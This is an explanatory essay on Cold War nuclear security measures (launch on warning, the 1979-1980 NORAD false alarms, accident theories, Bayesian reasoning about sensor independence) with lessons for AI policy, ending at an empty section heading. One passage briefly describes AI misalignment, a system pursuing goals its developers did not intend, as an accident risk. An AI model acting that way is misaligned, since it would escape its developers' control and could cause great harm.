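# Cold War security measures that raised nuclear accident and escalation risk, and what they suggest for AI policy

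## When does a security measure make catastrophe more likely?

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and each feared that the other might strike first. As precautions, both kept bombers and missiles ready to launch at short notice, spread weapons over many sites, built networks to warn of an attack, and kept much of this secret. Some of these precautions also raised the chance that a weapon would explode by accident or that a false alarm would start a war. Governments and companies working on artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, as they worry both about falling behind a rival and about losing control of what they build.

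### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

Deterrence means discouraging an enemy from attacking by making sure that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the force a country still has after the enemy has hit it. He thought many politicians and writers of the 1950s were badly wrong to believe that neither side would dare to use nuclear weapons once both had them. One journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept at separate points in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

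A country therefore needs a second-strike force: nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. After the attack, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews, who must then reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy the target. The country must also keep the force running through years of peace at a bearable cost, without too many accidents and false alarms. Wohlstetter counted this peacetime operation among the requirements of deterrence.

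If neither side has nuclear forces protected from attack, the side that strikes first may be the only one to survive, so even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied how such fears might reinforce each other. He used the example of a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet downstairs. Neither wants to fire, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

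Deterrence addresses deliberate attack. Two other dangers are weapon accidents, in which a crash, fire or electrical fault sets off a warhead nobody meant to use, and inadvertent escalation, which leads to a war, or a wider war, that no leader intended. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) listed many ways such escalation could start, including false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, mischief and a misreading of the enemy's intentions. He expected the odds to rise in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert and the reward for reacting quickly is greatest.

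The danger of a war that nobody decides to start can also deter governments from provoking a crisis. Schelling thought this risk was easier to believe in than a threat of deliberate mutual destruction. He also warned that a government that expected a crisis to be risky and came through it unharmed has little reason to think it had overestimated the risk, just as someone who survives one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette has little reason to think so.

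Still, the threat of retaliation cannot prevent an accident caused by a faulty switch. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls deterrence "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because serving one goal can harm the other. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan wrote that leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible": to be ready to destroy a huge range of targets at any moment, even after a devastating attack, and never to have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. Milan reprints the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

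Launch authority shows how the two goals conflict. A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut the lines to the forces before anyone could order a response. Feaver and Geers recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that President Eisenhower responded to this risk by letting certain commanders use nuclear weapons on their own in defined emergencies when there was no time to reach him. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders held some such authority. Delegation cost almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive a nuclear war, and it made disarming the country by killing its leaders harder for an enemy.

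But the arrangement works only if the commander can launch without help from above. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without an authorised code, would defeat the purpose if only Washington had the code. The commander must be able to issue an order that everyone further down the chain will accept as genuine, so he can also issue an unauthorised order that they will accept. Feaver and Geers consider that risk tolerable as long as commanders keep strictly to their instructions, but that was a lot to ask. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

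Warning systems have the same problem. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or make the opposite mistake and start a war. A better system can reduce both errors, but *The Strategy of Conflict* points out that on a fixed budget, a stricter guard against one usually means a looser guard against the other. More money can therefore ease the dilemma, and a cleverer procedure sometimes eases it considerably.

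The best early example is the rule SAC called "fail-safe". On a serious but uncertain warning, bombers would take off and then turn back unless they received a specific order to go on. Wohlstetter compared this with sending bombers to their targets unless somebody recalls them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 bombers take off under that alternative on a false alarm, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one flies on to its target is about 26%, and after ten such alarms it is about 95%. Under fail-safe, a bomber with a broken radio turns back. The drawback is that in a real war, the few bombers that never hear the order to proceed also turn back. Fail-safe let SAC protect its planes from destruction on the ground without committing them to attack. SAC could not do the same with missiles because, as Wohlstetter noted, nobody could reliably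 recall or divert them after launch.

### Two theories of accidents

How far good management can ease the dilemma depends on why accidents happen, and on this two schools of thought disagree.

In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces his theory of normal accidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

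Perrow blamed two properties of the system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads to the next part before people can step in. Some systems have only one of these properties. A university is complex, but a dean can be away for a week without serious harm. The cause of a dam failure is usually plain, even though dams are tightly coupled. Where both properties are present, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards, however hard people try. His chart of industries and institutions puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in this most dangerous category.

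He called such accidents "normal", by which he meant that they are an inescapable property of the system, even though they may be very rare. Catastrophes are rarer still, because they require bad luck as well as an accident. After the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases with the same potential in the United States over 20 years. None was as deadly, because the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. A clean record may therefore be weak evidence that a system is safe.

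High reliability theory is more hopeful. Its founders had noticed that some organisations did dangerous work under time pressure with remarkably few errors. The early cases included the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on this research. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay, quotes Sagan's summary that these theorists think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses, including imperfect rationality. Its leaders put safety first and say so consistently. It trains constantly, lets the people closest to a problem act on it, and studies its near misses, meaning events that could have led to catastrophe if other things had also gone wrong. It also relies heavily on redundancy, or back-up.

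The two schools disagree most directly about redundancy. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and fail independently, both fail together only once in 10,000. But a single cause, such as a fire, can disable both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If that happens once in 1,000 times, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000, eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Extra safeguards also add parts that can cause harm themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

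*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow and the high reliability school are both partly wrong. In its account, Perrow gave up on preventing accidents too early because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Perrow did recommend redesigning some systems, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The paper's criticism of the high reliability school goes deeper. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which makes it loosely coupled. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather because launching and landing planes safely is almost its only goal. In wartime it has other goals that compete with safety.

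This last objection matters greatly for nuclear forces. Even in peacetime, a bomber wing on alert cannot treat safety as its only job, because it must be ready to go to war that night. Sagan tested both theories against American nuclear history. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the air defence command's early warning system and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 near Thule in Greenland in 1968, according to Robertson's review of the book, *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan's conclusions were closer to Perrow's view. If the high reliability theorists are right, a government can adopt a risky security measure and then manage away most of the added danger, but if Perrow is right, some of that danger will remain whatever the government does.

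### Weighing attack against accident

In 1958 Wohlstetter wrote that protecting against attack through alertness, dispersal and mobility was making unintentional war more likely, though "to a smaller extent" than it reduced the risk of a planned one. He gave no figures for either effect. Their relative size matters because a security measure makes catastrophe less likely only if it cuts the risk of attack by more than it raises the risk of accident, meaning both weapon accidents and inadvertent escalation.

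Whether a security measure makes catastrophe more likely depends heavily on the level of each risk before the measure is adopted. In an invented example, a measure halves the yearly risk of attack and triples the yearly risk of accident. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real nuclear risk.

| Situation | Attack risk | Accident risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is the main danger | 2% → 1% | 0.2% → 0.6% | 2.2% → 1.6% |
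| Accident is the main danger | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1% → 3% | 1.2% → 3.1% |

The same measure removes more than a quarter of the total risk in the top row and more than doubles it in the bottom row. If these rates stayed constant for forty years, the measure would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe in the bottom row from about 38% to about 72%.

A government may not know which row describes its situation. The measure lowers the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points if attack is the main danger and raises it by 1.9 points if accident is. If *p* is the probability that attack is the main danger, the measure breaks even when 0.6 × *p* = 1.9 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1.9 ÷ 2.5, or 76%. A government that is 70% sure attack is the main danger should therefore still reject the measure.

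A measure that halves the risk of attack but triples the risk of an accident lowers the total risk only if the attack risk starts out more than four times as large as the accident risk. With a 1% attack risk and a 0.5% accident risk, the measure raises the total from 1.5% to 2%, even though attack was the larger risk.

Whether a security measure makes catastrophe more likely depends on its benefits as well as its side effects. Sagan had warned that adding guards at nuclear plants could backfire. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn accepted that the side effects were real, but replied that they show only that somebody needs to think the problem through, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. Accidents during nuclear alerts, however alarming, likewise have to be weighed against the alerts' benefits.

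The arithmetic also simplifies in two ways. It counts every catastrophe as equal, although one warhead exploding in a plane crash would do far less harm than a full nuclear exchange. A fuller version would weight each outcome by its damage. The bigger problem is that it treats attack and accident as separate risks, when one can cause the other. A government that sees an unexplained nuclear explosion on its own soil may think an attack has begun.

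Schelling built a small model of this interaction. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and war is worth 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Each side also has some known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, perhaps because somebody launches by mistake. If I hold back, I get 1 when the other side waits and −*h* when it attacks, for an average of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. If I attack, I get *h* when the other side waits and 0 when it attacks, for an average of (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

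If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, both sides can tolerate a risk of mistaken attack of up to 50%. If it is worth 90% as much, they can tolerate only 10%. Schelling had expected fear to multiply the danger step by step, but in this model it does not. Below the limit, the risk of war is only the risk from mistakes. Above it, at least one side does best to strike at once, the other knows this, and war becomes certain. The danger grows gradually only if people act from nervousness, with each side becoming more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. That seems to describe some crises fairly well, and both sides probably know *P* less accurately than the model assumes.

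In terms of the table, a measure that raises accident risk may raise the attack column too. Other measures can lower both. A protected second-strike force makes a surprise attack less rewarding, which lowers *h* and leaves more room for error before anyone panics. Wohlstetter made a similar point when he argued that such a force encourages both powers to reduce the chance of accidental war. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) described a new approach to arms control that aimed to make retaliatory forces "less accident-prone" and less dependent on striking quickly to survive. Schelling's model even implies that a country can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. Measures that rely on speed and readiness for protection call for the most suspicion.

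### Security-first policy and accident-dominated risk

A security-first policy ranks protection against a rival above protection against accidents with one's own technology. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on the main source of danger. Risk is accident-dominated when most of the chance of catastrophe comes from failure or loss of control, not from a rival's deliberate attack. In the bottom row of the table, which is an example of accident-dominated risk, a security-first policy can leave a country much less safe even though it protects against the rival exactly as its designers promised.

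Much of the debate about AI accidents concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Misalignment counts as an accident risk because a misaligned system could do great harm with no enemy involved.

People who most fear a rival's AI and people who most fear misalignment are, in effect, disagreeing about which row of the table describes the current situation, and neither side can settle this by measurement. CNAS expected the pursuit of technological superiority to increase the risk of losing control, but concluded that nobody can reliably estimate that risk. The 76% threshold is easy to calculate from four starting numbers, but none of those numbers is known for AI. Even for nuclear weapons, after decades of operation, accident figures have to come from near misses and judgments about how much luck was involved.

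## How did launch on warning turn false alarms into a danger of war?

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It depended on speed more than most Cold War security measures did. US officials also speak of "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, defined identically. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the policy, said that Strategic Air Command (SAC) used "launch under attack" for a slightly slower response, in which commanders waited for confirmation that an attack was under way (National Security Archive, 2019).

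### Why planners wanted the option

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) sits in a fixed silo whose location the enemy knows, so an incoming warhead may destroy it before it is launched. Once launched, it cannot be recalled, unlike a bomber sent out on a doubtful warning under SAC's fail-safe rule. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, saw that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them. In a 1968 history, SAC called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarines, whose missiles might hit the silo fields early enough to prevent a U.S. launch.

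Planners also wanted to hit Soviet missile bases, air bases and command centres quickly, and classed them as "time urgent". American missiles launched only after a Soviet attack would reach these targets late, if at all.

Launch on warning raised doubts almost as soon as the idea appeared. As the first ICBMs arrived, analysts for the National Security Council thought it essential not to launch them on a false warning, since nobody could recall them. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Kennedy, preferred other ways of protecting the missiles. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. In 1962 he also refused to deploy warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

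The United States acquired the capability anyway. The satellites went into service in the early 1970s, and Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. The Carter administration did not write the option into the nuclear war plan until the late 1970s. Its supporters at first envisaged a strike with ICBMs alone, but SAC persuaded Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, that the plan's goals also required bombers and submarine missiles. A false alarm could now, in principle, lead to an attack with all three.

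### Half an hour from launch to impact

A Soviet ICBM took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes how the warning system was meant to work in that time. Satellites detected the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and radars later tracked the missiles. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, so each served as a check on the other. Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), to the military command centre in the Pentagon and to an alternate centre in Maryland.

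Duty officers at the four posts then confer by telephone. They begin with a missile display conference, which the NORAD commander ends once he judges whether there is a threat. If he thinks there may be one, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, join a threat assessment conference, and some forces start moving to improve their chances of survival. The last step is a missile attack conference, which includes the president. As of October 1980, nobody had called one.

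The rough timetable below combines the 30-minute flight with figures from two sources. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's 2012 collection of documents on false alarms, puts the warning from satellites at 25 to 30 minutes and the warning from the northern radars at about 15. A 1975 RAND Corporation study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch.

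| Minutes after Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Satellites detect the launch, and duty officers begin to confer |
| About 15 | Northern radars pick up the missiles |
| 15–23 | Senior officers assess the threat, reach the president and explain the choices, and the president decides |
| About 23 | Last moment for an order if the missiles are to get clear |
| About 30 | First warheads land |

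A president who waits for the radars therefore has at most eight minutes, including the briefing. Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, believed the president had three to seven minutes to decide. In 1961 McNamara had assured a senator that a 15-minute warning was enough to assess the evidence, hold the conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. A critic in the Carter administration accepted that the president could decide in a few minutes, but thought policy should not require him to.

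Missiles from submarines leave even less time. In the 1960s the system that watched for launches off the American coast gave three to seven minutes of warning, no more than a Minuteman missile needed to get away. Submarine missiles could also destroy command posts and ground sensors before the ICBMs arrived, so officers could not count on the full half hour. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

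Alarms were routine, because a detector that never misses a launch also reacts to other sources of heat. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 missile display conferences for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 for detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences from January 1979 through June 1980. One followed the falling rocket, and another followed Soviet training launches from the Kuril Islands in March 1980. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the possible paths of one of those missiles covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. No missile or rocket prompted the other two conferences.

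### The attack that came from a test

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles approaching by the National Security Archive's count, more than 200 of them from submarines. The computers automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts. The staff could not at first tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

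In under a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors did not support the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the submarine missiles on the NORAD display. Brown wrote that the conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history page, puts the interval at eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without the president.

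Later accounts disagree about how US nuclear forces responded. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews were put on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, describes a full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. Brown had good reason to reassure the president, but his account is the closest to the event. Bomber crews did go to their planes in 1980, so later writers may have confused the incidents.

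According to the documents, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live warning display. Newspapers instead blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but were turned down for lack of funds.

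Brown told Carter that a repeat was no longer possible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. On two consecutive days in March 1980, test data entered the system as real data. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes one case, in which a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. Officers there recognised the mistake at once. The new rule had not stopped the data because it came in by a different route.

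The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials answered that parts of his message were inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He told his superiors that false alerts were not rare and that people's complacency in handling them disturbed him.

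### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. Less than two minutes after the first indication, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.

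The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack by 200 missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, then raised it to a threat assessment conference. By then everyone believed the data were wrong, and Hart and Goldwater explain that he raised it to close the matter and make sure all the posts knew there was no attack. But standing procedure required certain actions for any threat assessment conference, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. In Washington, the president's emergency plane had already taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980)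 sent to Brown.

Officers concluded within minutes that the attack was not real, but the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. An ICBM would have taken about that long to arrive from the Soviet Union.

Three days later NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement to try to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, while the Pentagon's showed six missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. A program that NORAD had installed after 3 June to catch the error did not catch it.

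Investigators traced the trouble to the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent circuit had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another path and stayed clear, and nobody at NORAD could see what the computers were sending out. This explanation is incomplete, because a stray 2 does not account for the six missiles on the Pentagon's screen, or for the 9,000 that had flashed up at the Maryland post during a much shorter episode on 28 May. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again.

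The officers had three clues that the attacks reported in June were false. The sensors that fed SAC and the Pentagon directly showed nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no military sense, and officers at different posts saw different attacks. If the faulty circuit had sent every post the same plausible number, the officers would have had only the first clue.

NORAD afterwards changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records a new rule that SAC would not react until NORAD had confidence in the warning or the sensors showed an attack directly. The rule would slightly delay SAC's response to a real attack, but it made SAC less likely to respond to a false warning.

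### What the reviews found

Senators Hart and Goldwater and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interpreted these events differently. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly judged the machines' information to be wrong. They also noticed an air of confusion among the command posts after everyone had agreed the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

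The GAO criticised NORAD's computers in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use a standard military computer that was not designed to process data as it arrived. It had too little capacity, and NORAD had to put off 49 requirements of the warning system indefinitely. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, but only one of the offices was at NORAD. The programme ran five years late. The GAO also told Congress that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on the warning screens.

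Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules for much of the computers' obsolescence. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. It attributed the false alarms to poor procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. GAO made the better case because it could show that NORAD had taken a normal amount of time to buy the system but unusually long to make it work.

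Bowsher (1985), then head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents, and that false events had not stopped. NORAD and the other command posts still processed some data differently and could reach different assessments from the same information. The replacement computers would not be ready before 1992.

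In June 1980 Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He trusted the people reading the screens, and assured Carter that there was no chance anyone would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous data. But he was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one, which is another example of the always/never dilemma.

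### Why most alarms are false

The officers' scepticism was sensible because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the warning system produces two serious false alarms a year. The first figure is invented, and the second is roughly in line with the four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. Over 1,000 years there would be 2,000 false alarms and one real one. Any single alarm therefore has about a 0.05% chance of being real, even if the system never misses an attack.

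A second sensor that also never misses an attack, but wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, would confirm 20 of the 2,000 false alarms along with the real one. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That is about a hundred times higher than with one sensor, but still far too low to justify a launch. A government that launched whenever both sensors reported an attack would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every fifty years.

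This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that one in ten false alarms has a cause that triggers both sensors, such as a fault in a computer that handles their data. The second sensor would then confirm 218 of the 2,000 false alarms: the 200 with a shared cause and 18 of the other 1,800. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real would fall to about 0.5%, removing most of the second sensor's benefit.

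A crisis has the opposite effect on the figures. Suppose relations are so bad that the chance of attack would be 1 in 10 if the crisis lasted a year.

| Evidence of attack | Chance it is real in calm times | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.05% | 5% |
| Two independent sensors | 5% | 83% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms with a common cause | 0.5% | 31% |

In a crisis, an attack warning from two sensors is alarming even if they share a hidden cause of error. But an adviser who assumes they are independent will tell the president that an attack is 83% likely, when a common cause may mean the true figure is 31%. Both figures start from a 1 in 10 chance of attack before the warnings, which is itself a guess, and frightened people may guess high. In calm times the same mistake hardly matters, because both estimates are low enough for everyone to wait.

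In November 1979, the same computer put a simulated attack on the screens of several command posts. Officers could reject it because data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles also reached SAC and the Pentagon by a separate path. This protection was incomplete because data from the northern radars, which would confirm an ICBM attack, went only to NORAD. Sagan has pointed out that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations with Moscow had been more tense.

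American responses to false alarms might also have alarmed the Soviet Union. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert too, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. How close any of these false alarms came to causing a war is still disputed.

### The critics and the defenders

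Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the government. In the autumn of 1979 Odom advised the White House to cancel the launch-under-attack option because he thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the missiles were under attack. He also thought the plan made little military sense, because many of the American missiles would strike silos that the Soviet Union had already emptied, and the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, warned that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The table gives a reason to take his warning seriously, since people will find a false alarm easiest to believe in a crisis.

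Brown had defended launch on warning in 1970, when he was a delegate to the arms talks with Moscow. He argued that a Soviet planner who wanted to destroy the Minuteman force would have to consider that the missiles might be gone when his warheads arrived. That would make the attack riskier and less attractive, even if no American president would ever launch on warning. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, also thought the option could strengthen deterrence. It was also cheaper than building thousands more missiles or moving them around the country.

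The defenders also stressed that launch on warning was an option for the president and that no computer could order it. In his directive on nuclear planning, President Reagan stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. The record of 1979 and 1980 supports the defenders. Under standing rules, a false alarm could start bomber engines and launch command planes, but firing a missile required a decision, and nobody was ever asked to make it.

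Still, the option has effects before anyone uses it, because missiles must be ready to fire within minutes and crews must practise firing them on warning. In Blair's view, writing launch under attack into the war plan also weakened older safeguards, such as the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The president, like the Soviet planner, faces uncertainty, and has only a few minutes to choose between losing the missiles and possibly starting a war by mistake. Reagan's formula deters best if Moscow thinks he might launch, even though it is safest if he has privately decided not to. We cannot tell from declassified documents what any president had privately decided.

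### What submarines change

Launch on warning is most useful to a country that would be disarmed without it. The United States was not in that position once it had missile submarines at sea, because an attacker could not find them all. Using figures from 2015, Wright notes that if a Russian attack destroyed all 450 American ICBMs in their silos, submarines would still carry about 1,050 of the two forces' roughly 1,500 warheads. He finds it absurd to think that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not.

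The comparison is persuasive about deterrence, but it leaves out some complications. Submarines need an order to fire, and a surprise attack might stop it from reaching them. Launching the ICBMs early is one way to address that problem, but airborne command posts and delegated authority also address it, and neither requires a president to act on a warning alone. A surviving submarine force also did not satisfy planners who wanted to destroy urgent targets quickly. They wanted to fight a nuclear war on better terms, which is a weaker reason than deterrence to accept the risk of starting one by accident, and Odom's objection about empty silos weakens it further.

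Officials who kept the missiles on alert after the Cold War also argued that presidents should have as many options as possible. Wright replied that governments often give up options because they are dangerous, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. The officials also argued that if both sides took their missiles off alert, they might race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright proposed removing launch on warning from the war plans so that neither side would have a reason to do so. That works only if leaders trust the plan to hold under pressure, and the history of these plans does not give them reason to. But even an imperfect version would give a president more time than the present arrangement does.

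### Launch postures and AI in 2025 and 2026

Neither George W. Bush nor Barack Obama changed the American posture as president, although both had criticised it. Kimball wrote in 2019 that the United States and Russia each kept hundreds of warheads ready to fire within minutes of a presidential order, and that both countries' leaders kept the option of retaliating before confirming a nuclear explosion on their territory.

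Soviet leaders came to launch on warning later than the Americans because their early warning systems were at first too poor to support it. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as those systems improved. Yet in September 1983 a new Soviet system falsely reported a small American missile attack. President Putin publicly described such a posture in October 2018. China long relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack, but the US Defense Department has reported in recent years that China is building silos, warning satellites and radars so that it too could launch on warning.

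These postures remain in place, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. That September, Kimball (2026) urged the nuclear powers in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. He reported that the American, Russian and Chinese militaries were racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems to process more information faster. He worried that commanders under pressure would trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, a tendency known as automation bias, and that faster warfare would leave even less time to think.

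AI could also make warnings more accurate. In the calm-times example, cutting the second check's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 5% to 33%. The gain depends on the second check staying independent of the first. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors by comparing NORAD's processed picture with direct reports from the satellites and radars. If officers saw only a single assessment that one AI system had made from all the sensor data, they would have nothing to compare it with.

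Most governments that discuss the subject agree that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball thinks this principle is necessary but too vague, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means or how to verify it. He proposes regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Dropping launch on warning would give a president more time to decide, which neither proposal would do, because a president who intends to wait for the first explosions can wait to see whether an alarm is false.

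## Why did constant readiness lead to accidents with nuclear weapons?

A bomber already in the air does not have to escape an attack, so a president can wait to find out whether a warning is true. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) therefore kept some nuclear-armed bombers flying around the clock for most of the 1960s, a practice called airborne alert. This eased the pressure to act on false alarms, whereas launch on warning increased it. But airborne alert also put hydrogen bombs in the air every day, and some of the planes carrying them crashed.

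### Bombers in the air around the clock

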